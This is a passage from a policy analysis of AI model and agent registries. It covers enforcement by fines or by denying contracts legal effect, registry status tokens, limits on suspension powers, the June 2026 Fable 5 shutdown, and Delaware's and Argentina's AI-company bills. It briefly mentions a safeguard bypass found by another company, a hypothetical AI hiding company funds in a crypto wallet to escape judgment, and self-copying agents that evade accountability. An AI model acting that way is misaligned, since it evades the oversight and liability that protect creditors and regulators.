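| Customers withhold 2% | $10 million | 27 |
| Customers withhold 10% | $50 million | 137 |
| Charge of $1 million a day | $365 million | 1,000 |

Customers would need to withhold only one dollar in every 1,370 to match today's charge. But the last row raises a serious objection to the premise. If the aim is only a larger penalty, raising the fine is simpler, because a legislature can set it at any level. A fine of $1 million a day would cost this developer far more than its customers are ever likely to withhold.

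Loss of effect has a different advantage in that it doesn't require an official to hold a hearing, since a customer who doesn't want to pay a bill already has a reason to invoke it. This matters only if officials tend not to impose the fines available to them.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has tried both refusing publication and imposing fines to get clinical trials registered. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it. For trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register before enrollment started. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

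Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, compared the contents of the main US register before and after the deadline. Between 20 May and 11 October, the register grew by 73%, from 13,153 trials to 22,714, and the number of organisations filing almost tripled, from 667 to 1,969. Federal law already required companies to register trials under an application to study a new drug if they tested effectiveness against serious or life-threatening conditions. Company studies under such applications still rose from 2,010 to 3,516. Company studies outside them, which the law did not cover, rose from 77 to 1,348.

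The entries also became more useful. The law required companies to name the treatment but did not specify how informative the name had to be, and some had written little more than "investigational drug". The journal editors warned that they would treat uninformative fields as inadequate registration (ICMJE, 2005). Merck's vague entries fell from 120 of 132 records in May to one of 184 by October. Companies were less forthcoming about a trial's main outcome measure, which was optional. They left it blank in 24% of the trials they added, and Novartis filled it in for only 8 of 239.

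This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the jump followed public anger about undisclosed safety problems with the drugs Paxil and Vioxx. Some of the jump also came from a rush to meet the deadline. Japan's register had a similar peak around September 2005, after which registrations stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. The US register kept growing. It held 36,249 trials in May 2007 (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007, *Issues in the registration of clinical trials*), some months before Congress passed a broader registration law.

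Over a longer period the journals' rule looks weaker. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) combined 40 studies covering 8,773 published trials. Researchers had registered an estimated 53% of the trials. In the studies that checked dates, they had registered an estimated 20% before the trial began. The registered share did rise, from 25% of trials published in 2005 to 52% of those published in 2015.

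Researchers rejected by one journal can submit to another. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) followed 176 trials submitted to The BMJ between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Journals eventually published 155 of them (88%), including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the same registration rule. Of the 72 researchers who answered the submission form's question about registration, 60 wrongly said they had registered in advance.

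The US duty to report results relies on fines. Sponsors of certain trials must post their results within a year of completing the main measurements, and under detailed rules in force since 2017, they can be fined more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 40.9% on time and 63.8% overall. The rate of timely reporting had not improved since July 2018 and was lowest, at 31.4%, for trials sponsored by the US government. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but found no sign that it had imposed any.

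Little has changed since. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum fine to $14,724 a day for each study, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. The FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely subject to the duty had no results on the register, and on 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table listed eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October.

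A legal duty seems to have some effect even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had posted results for 46% of 1,091 trials, compared with 77% in an earlier study of trials under a federal mandate. The two groups differ in other ways, so the mandate may not explain the whole gap.

Compliance was much higher among companies that won the FDA's approval for a product. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, studied trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Before the 2007 law applied, companies had registered 64% of these trials and posted results for 10%. They registered and posted results for all 41 trials that the law covered, and posted most of those results within 30 days of approval. For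 high-risk heart devices, registration rose from 50% to 98% and reporting from 15% to 84%, according to *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*. These samples leave out products that failed, whose makers have less reason to publish, but they fit the idea that firms file when they need something from the authority.

### How far the comparison carries

The medical evidence gives moderate support to a rule that works without officials. Part of the difference in compliance between registering trials and reporting their results may come from the work and embarrassment involved, since registering means filling in a form at the start, while reporting means preparing detailed tables at the end, sometimes about a drug that failed. The numbers also measure different things. Zarin and colleagues counted registrations without knowing how many trials should have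 been on the register. If the 53% in Trinquart and colleagues' review is the better measure of the journals' success, the journals did no better than the FDA, which had not used its power to impose fines, although the review included many journals that never adopted the rule.

No one tested a fine that officials regularly imposed, either. The FDA's record shows that a large fine on paper achieves less than its size suggests, but it does not show what New York could achieve by collecting its charges every time.

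A journal editor can also check every paper before publication, much as a trading venue can turn away a client without the required identifier, whereas a court sees only the few contracts that end in a lawsuit, perhaps years later. An AI provider might accept that distant risk, even though a researcher would not accept certain rejection. However, a statute binds every court in the state, so a provider could not avoid the rule by finding a more lenient judge, as researchers can by finding a more lenient journal.

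New York officials are less likely than the FDA to leave fines unused, mainly because they have fewer registrants to oversee. The FDA has to watch thousands of trials, while New York's office has a small group of very large companies and can telephone any that miss the deadline. If New York had to register deployments, its problem would be closer to the FDA's, since one provider alone might account for 20,000 entries.

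### The rule that survives best

The most defensible rule would prevent an unregistered company from enforcing its own contract to supply the model, without affecting anyone else's rights. The company should first receive a warning, and the restriction should end when it files for registration.

Suppose a developer misses New York's deadline of 1 January 2027. On 15 January the regulator or a customer sends it a written notice, and it has 30 days to file. If it files in time, it keeps all its contractual rights. If it does not file until 1 April, it cannot collect unpaid fees for service between 14 February and 31 March, or use its liability cap against claims for damage in that period. During those 46 days, customers may cancel and recover prepayments for unused service. From 1 April the developer can enforce its remaining contracts again, but only for later service.

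On a $5 million annual subscription, the developer would risk losing about $630,000 in fees, compared with daily charges totaling $90,000 over the whole delay. That potential loss would give the developer a strong reason to file but would not ruin it. Letting customers send the notice matters because the rule would otherwise depend on officials, as the fine does. If a late filing also restored past fees, the developer could safely wait to file until it needed to sue someone.

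Judges should be able to make exceptions. They could let the developer collect payment if the state's portal had failed, or if the customer had signed knowing that the registry entry was missing and planning never to pay. The developer would have to prove any claim that it was exempt. The customer could still sue over defects, leaks and broken promises, and the orders it had placed through the model would remain valid.

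New York would still need its fine, and probably a larger one, for developers that keep their models in-house or can afford a few unpaid bills. Because the state has so few companies to monitor, withholding legal effect as well would help only a little. It would be more useful for a register of deployments, because no office could pursue every missing entry, and the company that should have registered would usually be a party to the affected contracts.

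## Checks by customers and suspension of a registration

Customers can refuse to buy from an unregistered developer, whereas a court that refuses to enforce the developer's bill acts months or years after the sale. Hadfield would therefore require commercial buyers to confirm that a model is registered, and penalise those that don't. Employers already have to confirm that a new recruit may work in the country, and banks have to confirm that a company is properly registered before they open an account for it.

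Suppose a hospital group wants to buy a model and finds no entry for it in the registry. Using the model would expose the group to a penalty, so it buys from another developer. The first developer loses the sale and has a reason to register, although no official has contacted it. If it registers and officials later suspend the registration, every commercial buyer must stop using the model at once. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch".

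The 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues would have put the same duty on individuals and government bodies. Hadfield now suggests limiting it to businesses, so the authorities would not have to take action against individuals such as students over the chatbots they use. McKernon and colleagues treat the buyer's duty as the main way to enforce registration and fines on developers as secondary.

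A breach of the buyer's duty need not invalidate a contract. In the sample record above, the registrar suspended a model from 4 to 9 May. If the manufacturer used that model to order its circuit boards on 6 May, it could be fined, but the order would still bind both sides. The statute should say so expressly, because a court might otherwise decide that a ban on using the model makes the order an illegal contract.

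The manufacturer's subscription needs its own rule, because the manufacturer has promised to pay for a model it is no longer allowed to use. The simplest rule is to stop the fees during the suspension. A mistaken suspension would then be expensive for the provider, which is one reason to be careful about who can order one.

The duty to check registration should fall on the company that calls the model directly, because it knows which models it pays for and its customers often don't.

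### Europe's rule on trading without an identifier

The European Union has tested a duty of this kind on a large scale in financial law. A legal entity identifier is a 20-character code linked to a public record of a company's name, address and owners. Under Article 13 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590*, an investment firm may not carry out a reportable trade for an eligible client until it has the client's code. The firm must also check that the code is in the global database and belongs to that client. Article 13 does not make a trade void if the firm breaches these rules.

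The rule took effect on 3 January 2018, and companies rushed to register before then. Issuers gave out 5,601 codes in January 2017 and 163,059 that December. GLEIF, the foundation that runs the system, reported in its *Global LEI System Business Report* (2018) that 77% of the almost 500,000 codes issued in 2017 came in the last quarter. GLEIF also reported that active codes worldwide rose from 503,000 in mid-2017 to 1,123,000 at the end of March 2018.

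These worldwide totals don't show what share of affected clients had a code. But the timing leaves little doubt that the new European rules drove the growth, and GLEIF also attributes it mainly to them. Issuers were still giving out about 55,000 codes in the last quarter of 2018, roughly three times as many as in the first quarter of 2017, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2019).

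The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019), which covered 24 jurisdictions and the EU, supports the same explanation. It found that companies adopted the codes mainly where regulators required them. One large international bank told the reviewers that 69% of its European customers had a code, compared with 29% of its American customers and 4% of those in Asia and the Pacific.

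Even so, ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, softened the rule two weeks before it began, because it had learned that some investment firms would not get codes from all their clients in time (ESMA, 2017). For six months, a firm could trade for a client without a code if the client first handed over the documents the firm needed to apply for one.

The authorities also had to change their computer systems, which had been set to reject a trade report if its code was missing or had been issued after the trade, according to the trade association ICMA. During the grace period, the systems accepted codes issued after the trade, as Regulation Tomorrow's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018) explains. The period ended on 2 July 2018, after the authorities saw a "significant increase" in coverage, according to ESMA's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July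 2018* (2018).

The rule worked less well at keeping records current. Companies are supposed to confirm their details every year, but by January 2019 only 52% of the British codes due for renewal had been renewed, and 46% of the American ones. Investment firms had to obtain a client's code but did not have to make sure the client renewed it. The Financial Stability Board also gives figures for some 350,000 parties to derivatives contracts, who did have to renew their own codes. Fewer than 1% of the codes in their trade reports had lapsed. A buyer's duty to check an AI system's registration should therefore continue after the purchase, because a single check at signing would miss a later lapse or suspension.

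AI would be a harder case in two ways. A code cost about $65 or less in most countries by 2019 and required only basic facts, while registering a frontier model may require the developer to describe its training and tests. Investment firms also answer to a regulator that receives a report of each trade, but nobody collects a similar report each time a manufacturer calls a model.

### A query at every call, or a signed token

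Buyers would need software to carry out a continuing duty to check registration. Hadfield suggests that a buyer might check a model's status each time it calls the model. For a service with a billion calls a day, the registry would have to answer an average of about 11,600 queries a second.

The alternative is a status token, a short statement such as "entry FM-2027-0412-3 was active at 14:00; valid until 15:00". The registry signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The buyer's software stores the token and reuses it for every call until it expires. The number of queries then depends on the number of buyers and how often they renew, not on the number of calls they make.

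The table assumes that 20,000 business customers make the billion calls, that each customer keeps one token, and that calls and renewals are spread evenly over the day. On average, a customer is halfway through its token's lifetime when a suspension begins, and the last column uses that average.

| Life of token | Queries a day | Longest delay before a suspension takes effect | Calls made after the suspension |
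|---|---|---|---|
| No token, query at every call | 1 billion | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 minute | 28.8 million | 1 minute | 350,000 |
| 5 minutes | 5.8 million | 5 minutes | 1.7 million |
| 1 hour | 480,000 | 1 hour | 21 million |
| 1 day | 20,000 | 1 day | 500 million |

Checking the registration every five minutes looks like a good compromise for most models. It cuts the registry's work by more than 99% compared with a query at every call, and few dangers are so urgent that a five-minute delay would matter. A day between checks is too long if the model is helping someone attack a hospital's computers.

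The provider could reduce the load even further by collecting one token every five minutes, which would take 288 queries a day, and attaching a copy to each answer. The provider could not forge a token, and after a suspension it could reuse the last one for five minutes at most. Buyers could keep the tokens as proof that they had checked, which would protect them from a penalty. A token proves only that the entry is active, so buyers would still need hardware reports or tests of the answers to know that the provider was running the registered model.

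### When the checking server does not answer

Web browsers have faced the same problem with website certificates. A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site of, say, a bank. If a thief steals the bank's secret key, the organisation that issued the certificate revokes it. Under a system called OCSP, the browser could check with the issuer's server whether a certificate was still valid.

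The volume of queries was manageable. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, handled about 340 billion a month at the peak in early 2025, or some 140,000 a second, according to its *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025). That is twelve times the load in the AI example if every call triggered a query. Stored copies answered most of the queries. A delivery network received 83 billion a week, while the issuer's own servers handled only 11 billion, according to Helme's *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*.

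The system failed because many browsers loaded the page even when their query went unanswered. Refusing would have cut users off from thousands of sites whenever an issuer's server broke down. But a thief who can intercept a user's connection to the bank can usually also block the query, so the check failed in the case it was meant for. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025) concludes that browsers either skipped the check or made it in a way that added no security.

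Let's Encrypt closed its certificate-status service in August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons, as it explains in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*. Each query told the issuer which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting, and a government could have forced the issuer to keep a record. Similarly, if customers queried an AI registry every time they called a model, the registry would learn which companies used which models, and when. Let's Encrypt now publishes lists of revoked certificates, which browsers can use without revealing which sites their users visit. An AI registry could likewise publish a list of suspended registrations, which would usually be empty with only a few dozen frontier models registered.

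An AI law has to specify what buyers should do when the registry is down. If they had to stop whenever a query failed, a one-hour outage would block about 42 million calls in the example above, and anyone who could knock the registry offline could halt much of the economy's AI. But letting buyers carry on indefinitely would allow a company to ignore a suspension by blocking its own connection to the registry.

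A better rule would set the renewal interval and the expiry time separately. Software could fetch a new token every five minutes, but each token would stay valid for 24 hours. Normally a suspension would take effect within five minutes, because the new token would replace the old one. During an outage, buyers could rely on their last token for up to a day and would then have to stop. A buyer could get the same extra day by deliberately blocking renewals, so the law should treat blocking as a violation. For models that pose an acute danger, the registrar could issue tokens that expire sooner. The same rule must apply to tokens that the provider attaches, because otherwise a provider could keep supplying the previous day's token.

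### Internal use, downloaded weights and essential services

A developer that uses a model only inside its own company has no buyer to check the register. The 2023 proposal mentions that a developer's service providers could also ask for evidence of registration, so a cloud company could refuse to rent out computers for an unregistered model. A developer with its own data centres would escape this check too, and officials would have to inspect it directly.

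Downloaded weights are harder to control, because a company can run its copy without contacting anyone. Hadfield doesn't settle whether such a company should have to check the register, and notes that open models were then considerably smaller than GPT-4. Some have since passed GPT-4 in size and ability, so lawmakers can't postpone the question. They could require any business running a registered open model to fetch a token every day and keep it for inspectors. Law-abiding businesses such as insurers would probably comply, so a suspension would stop them from using the model, but criminal gangs would keep running their copies.

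A suspension can also do harm when customers obey it, especially if they provide essential services. Suppose a hospital uses one model to draft letters and to flag possible strokes on brain scans. If officials suspend the model because it helps hackers, the stroke alerts add little to that danger, and stopping them overnight could kill patients. The hospital should have perhaps 30 days to move to another registered model. If officials suspend the model because it misreads scans, the hospital should stop the alerts immediately but could keep using the model to draft letters. A blanket exemption for hospitals would allow the faulty alerts to continue.

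A power grid operator that lets a model control its switches has good reason to disconnect it if hackers can manipulate it, but can do so safely only if staff can take over. Operators of such systems should have to file a fallback plan with the deployment entry and practise using it. The registrar would then know, before suspending a model, which services depended on it and how soon each could run without it.

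### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already shut down two frontier models without a register. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

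The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved it on 26 June. The department then lifted the controls, and access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

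One letter was enough because Anthropic obeyed it. Customer checks would add little when a domestic provider complies with orders, but much more when a provider refuses or is abroad. The episode also shows that a partial suspension works only if software can distinguish the forbidden uses from the permitted ones.

Critics of using a registry to switch off models can point to how officials reached this decision. Third Way, a think tank that favours mandatory vetting of AI models, says in *Check Before Launch* that the order did not follow a systematic evaluation or any finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. Another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier tests. The Free Press Journal reported that the company was Amazon. Anthropic said that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same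 software flaws.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem. The shutdown may also have done some good, because while the models were off, the company trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. But a written warning with a deadline might have led it to train the same filter without cutting off a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

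Political abuse is harder to prove than error, but the circumstances make the suspicion reasonable. The order came three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in the dispute over autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. A federal judge paused it, but a federal appeals court refused a stay in the other case, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The power to suspend a registration would be even more useful than the label to an official with a grudge, because every buyer in the country would have to obey the suspension.

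### Limits on the power to suspend

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process that is fair, transparent and based on technical facts. A registration law could provide one by separating ordinary cases from emergencies.

In an ordinary case, such as an out-of-date filing, the registrar would write to the provider, identify the model version and the fault, and allow 14 days for a reply. In an emergency, the registrar could suspend the registration first but would have to give written reasons within a day. The suspension would lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it. If this rule had applied to the June order, the government would have had to persuade a judge by 19 June or let the models return. Fable 5 came back 12 days after that date.

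The statute should list the permitted grounds for suspending a registration, such as a false filing or documented evidence of serious danger. A provider's refusal to sell to the army would not be on the list. Some evidence must stay secret, because publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help people bypass them. The provider and the judge should still see all of it, and the public could get a short summary.

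Suspension should also come in stages where the danger allows. The registrar might first close the model to new customers, then block a risky function such as running code, and stop all use only if those steps failed. Each stage would need its own status in the token so buyers' software could apply it automatically. Appeals should go to one named court with a deadline for a first ruling, to avoid conflicting interim decisions like those over the Pentagon's label. To guard against mistakes, two officials should have to sign each suspension, and the registrar should keep a permanent log of all suspensions.

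Even with these limits, officials could suspend a model because it is dangerous, although its developer had filed a complete and true form. Hadfield proposes a register without quality tests, but such a suspension would make it work more like a licence. Her own example of a reason for suspension is a developer that discloses dangerous capabilities its rivals haven't yet looked for. If reporting a danger can lead to suspension, developers will be tempted to test less or write vaguer reports. The registrar could reduce this temptation by giving developers that promptly report a danger a chance to fix it before any suspension, and by suspending immediately only for concealment or imminent harm.

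Officials might also avoid the procedure by using another law. The June order relied on export controls, so even a registration statute with excellent safeguards would not have restrained it. To prevent this, the legislature would have to apply the same time limits and court review to any order that withdraws a model already in use.

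## Registering AI agents and giving them legal personality

Suspending a model stops every agent that runs on it, but a supplier who receives a bad order still has to find out which agent placed it and who set that agent to work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect this to be unusually hard. Unlike an employee, who has one body and usually one name, an AI agent can copy itself, divide a task among the copies, merge with other agents and then disappear.

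Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030. A householder accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults other companies' agents and uses a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The small agents that examined the router no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that approved the connection. Swarms like this are already in use. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task.

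### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two senses of identity. "Thin" identity connects each AI action to a human principal, which a claimant needs to start a lawsuit. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another as actors with stable goals, so a penalty can reach the agent that misbehaved. They think the law will need both, because owners will not see most of what a long-running agent decides, and fining an owner may not change what the agent does. Their argument is practical and does not depend on AIs being conscious.

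Resolving a contract dispute usually requires only thin identity. The circuit-board supplier wants its money from the manufacturer and does not care which copy of the purchasing agent sent the order.

To provide both, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AIs, such as permission to spend $5,000 on packaging. An act would have to carry the certificate to count legally as the company's. A rogue copy of an AI could not bind the company without the certificate, but a supplier who accepted an order without it would have no contract with the company.

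The human owners provide the thin identity, and competition is meant to produce the thick one. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the managers of an A-corp should share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money. The survivors would behave like single actors and take care to avoid fines.

This is a prediction about an economy that does not exist yet, and it assumes that AIs cannot easily get resources elsewhere. The threat of a judgment would do little to deter an AI that could first move the company's money into a hidden cryptocurrency wallet.

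### An identifier, a bond or a legal person

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more modest scheme, which came out of a workshop of 25 people from AI laboratories, universities, industry and regulators that August. The principal registers an agent with a third-party registry and receives a pseudonymous identifier for it. As with a number plate, a supplier sees a number instead of a name but can ask the registry to trace it. The registry also holds a profile of the agent, listing the models it uses, its principal, what it may do and who approved that.

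A supplier could ignore an agent's identifier on an order for a box of screws, confirm that the identifier exists for a larger order, and ask for parts of the profile before a very large one. The scheme needs no new law or public body. A missing identifier therefore does not affect a contract, though it may make others unwilling to deal with the agent.

The scheme in *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) also relies on voluntary registration, but offers registrants more in return. It has three tiers. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes it a "legal-governance object" with defined attributes, and gives the people behind it legal protections. Full registration adds a surety bond, which guarantees money for claimants, and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. The reward for registering is limited liability, which courts could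 remove if someone abused it. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, which would attract more registrants without a government mandate.

| Design | What registration creates | What is missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop scheme | A traceable link to a principal | The link, but no legal right |
| Werbach, basic tier | A unique identifier | Visibility to the legal system |
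| Werbach, standard tier | A legal object with protections | The protections |
| Werbach, full tier | The same, with a bond | The money set aside for claimants |
| A-corp and similar companies | A legal person | The company itself |

The company-style proposals go furthest in making registration a condition of legal effect. An AI provider that breaks an ordinary registration rule might lose the right to collect its fees, but it still exists. An AI company does not legally exist until its registration takes effect, so before then it cannot own a bank account, sue a supplier or be sued by one. Lawyers call this constitutive registration because the entry in the register creates the company.

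Even so, a contract made before registration need not be lost. People have long signed contracts for companies that did not exist yet, and section 51 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 generally makes the person who purported to act for the company personally liable. An AI agent is not a person, so a court would have to look for whoever deployed it. A statute on AI companies should name that deployer as the party to the contract. The deployer would then lose its limited liability for failing to register, and the supplier would keep its contract.

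### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware. A detailed draft from its General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026, version dated 2 June), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC) within a temporary testing programme.

The applicant must itself be a Delaware entity, and it first applies to a committee chaired by the Secretary of State. It must name a contact person and disclose convictions, judgments and enforcement actions against itself and its key staff. It must describe what it wants to test, the risks to customers and outsiders, and how it would wind the test down. It must also list the state rules it wants to avoid, prove that it and the AIC will have enough capital, and swear that it can shut the AI agent off.

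The committee normally has 30 days to decide. This step is a licence, because the committee must judge whether the applicant understands its own project and can protect customers if the test fails, and nobody can appeal a refusal.

The second filing is a short certificate of formation. It gives the names of the AIC and its single owner, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent. It must also state that an AI agent runs the business and describe the AIC's purpose, and it may not contain anything else. The AIC exists once the certificate takes effect, and it can then sue and be sued in its own name.

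The certificate does not identify the AI. The operating agreement between the owner and the AIC summarizes the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the draft does not require them to file it. The owner can replace the model without amending the agreement as long as the summary stays accurate. A supplier can therefore look up who owns the AIC but would need a separate model or deployment entry to learn what software runs it.

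Under the draft, an AIC that does not pay its $1,000 annual tax cannot sue in the state's courts, though its contracts remain valid. After three years without payment, the Secretary of State must cancel its certificate. A transfer of the AIC is void if the owner does not amend the certificate.

An AIC in the programme could deal only with other organisations, not individuals. Before dealing with an organisation, it would have to disclose its owner, registration number, liability protection and the date the test ends. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the Act would expire after 36 months.

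The draft is not law. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, reported that legislators would probably introduce it in 2027, and it needs a three-fifths majority in each house. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presented the plan in *Fortune* in July. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points to the conflict of interest, since Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would run the programme, and John Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, the firm building the system.

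### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei's government sent a new companies bill to the Argentine Senate on 1 June 2026, according to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, covers any company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for ordinary operations. The company would be liable with its own assets for damage its AI causes.

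The bill requires much less than Delaware's draft. An automated company would have to record its status in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators that the company would otherwise keep all the obligations of an ordinary share company, according to Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026). The legal person would be the company rather than the software it uses.

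The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members set rules that run as code on a shared digital ledger. A DAO could register only if it identified all its ultimate owners, and it would need human representatives. The head of the companies registry said existing anonymous DAOs would not be accepted under the bill, Infobae reported.

Milei had gone further in a newspaper article, describing a "non-human corporation" that could have human shareholders but would not need them, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Such a company would have no thin identity. Senators objected, and in August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, promised changes. She said the management body should include at least one legal person able to control automated systems, according to La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado*. Another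 company could meet that requirement, because a legal person need not be human. El Cronista, however, reported that the new text would require identifiable humans. A separate bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies would require responsibility to rest with identifiable human beings.

The government's bill was still before the Senate in the autumn, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) lists eleven items for the special session of Congress in December, and the bill is not among them. Congress may debate only the listed items in that session, according to El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026), so the bill will not pass this year unless the government adds it to the list.

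### An agent copied 1,000 times in a minute

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent makes 1,000 copies of itself in a minute, and each copy orders parts from a different supplier. A register with an entry for every agent would have to process almost 17 new entries a second for this one company.

In the workshop scheme, each copy could carry an identifier that leads back to the manufacturer, so every supplier could find the right defendant. The spending limit is a harder problem. If the agent's profile allows orders of up to $50,000, 1,000 copies that all respect the limit could spend $50 million. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to track agents' ancestry and permissions over time. This would let a registry apply one limit to the whole family, but they do not propose a rule for dividing that limit among its members.

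Werbach's bond raises the same question. With 1,000 copies, a shared $1 million bond comes to $1,000 per copy, while a separate bond for each would require $1 billion. A shared bond that rises with total spending would be more practical.

An AIC needs only one entry however many copies it uses, because the copies are like new staff. But the Delaware draft protects the owner from liability for the AI's mistakes only if the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted. Suppose the AIC has $600,000 more than the required minimum, and each of 1,000 copies places an order that overpays by $1,000. By a simple count, the first 600 orders use up the surplus, and the owner may not be protected for the other 400. A court would need to know the sequence in which the copies acted within that minute, so the agents' logs would need precise times.

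### Two agents merged after a breach

Suppose the agent agrees to buy parts and then wrongly refuses delivery. The manufacturer later sells the agent to a second company, which merges it with its own agent. The supplier's claim is still against the manufacturer, because merging two programs does not transfer a debt. But the supplier may know only the old agent's identifier, and if the registry had replaced the old principal with the new one, the supplier would sue the wrong company. The registry should keep retired identifiers and show who the principal was on any past date. A bond should also stay in place until the deadline for bringing claims has passed.

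If an AIC had broken the contract, it would still owe the money after its AI merged with another company's. The Delaware draft has no procedure for merging two AICs. If an AIC loses its AI manager, its owner must appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

The supplier would mainly worry that the owner had already taken the AIC's assets. The draft forbids payments to the owner that leave the AIC short of capital, and an owner who knowingly takes one must repay the excess. If the AIC instead overpaid a friendly company for worthless advice, the supplier would have to rely on the ordinary law against cheating creditors.

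The merger does more damage to thick identity. A fine on the old company would no longer deter the AI that caused the breach, because it now works with someone else's money. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to keep out AIs with different goals, but here the human owners arranged the merger.

### An agent whose principal has vanished

A sole trader could set up an agent to sell phone cases, pay for two years of computing in advance and disappear. The agent would keep taking orders after the stock ran out. Customers could use its pseudonymous identifier to find the trader's name and address, but the trader would have left. The registry could limit the harm by asking principals to confirm every month that they are still responsible for their agents, and suspending the identifiers of those who don't reply. Werbach's full tier would protect customers better, because they could claim on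 the bond, up to its value.

The Delaware draft would require an AIC to have a registered agent with a staffed office in the state, where creditors could deliver court papers. If that failed, they could serve the Secretary of State. An owner that dissolved or went bankrupt would automatically stop being the owner. An AIC without an owner would have to close down and pay its debts, and a court could appoint a receiver to do this.

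However, an owner that merely stops answering messages is still the owner. The AI could keep trading until officials revoked its approval, a court dissolved the company after a creditor or the state applied, or three years of unpaid tax led to cancellation. Failure to answer the registered agent for, say, 60 days should be a separate ground for closing an AIC.

### Liability shields

Critics of both bills fear that owners will take the profits and leave the losses with the AI company. Pablo Serdán, an Argentine lawyer, said in El Destape's *Empresas sin empleados, dueños invisibles y justicia offshore* that the automated company would create a businessman who bears no risk. In the United States, Jenkins (2026) asked why anyone would want an entity that protects the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter of the Delaware proposal,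 told Spotlight Delaware that the AIC works like any limited liability company, whose owners are not automatically liable for its debts.

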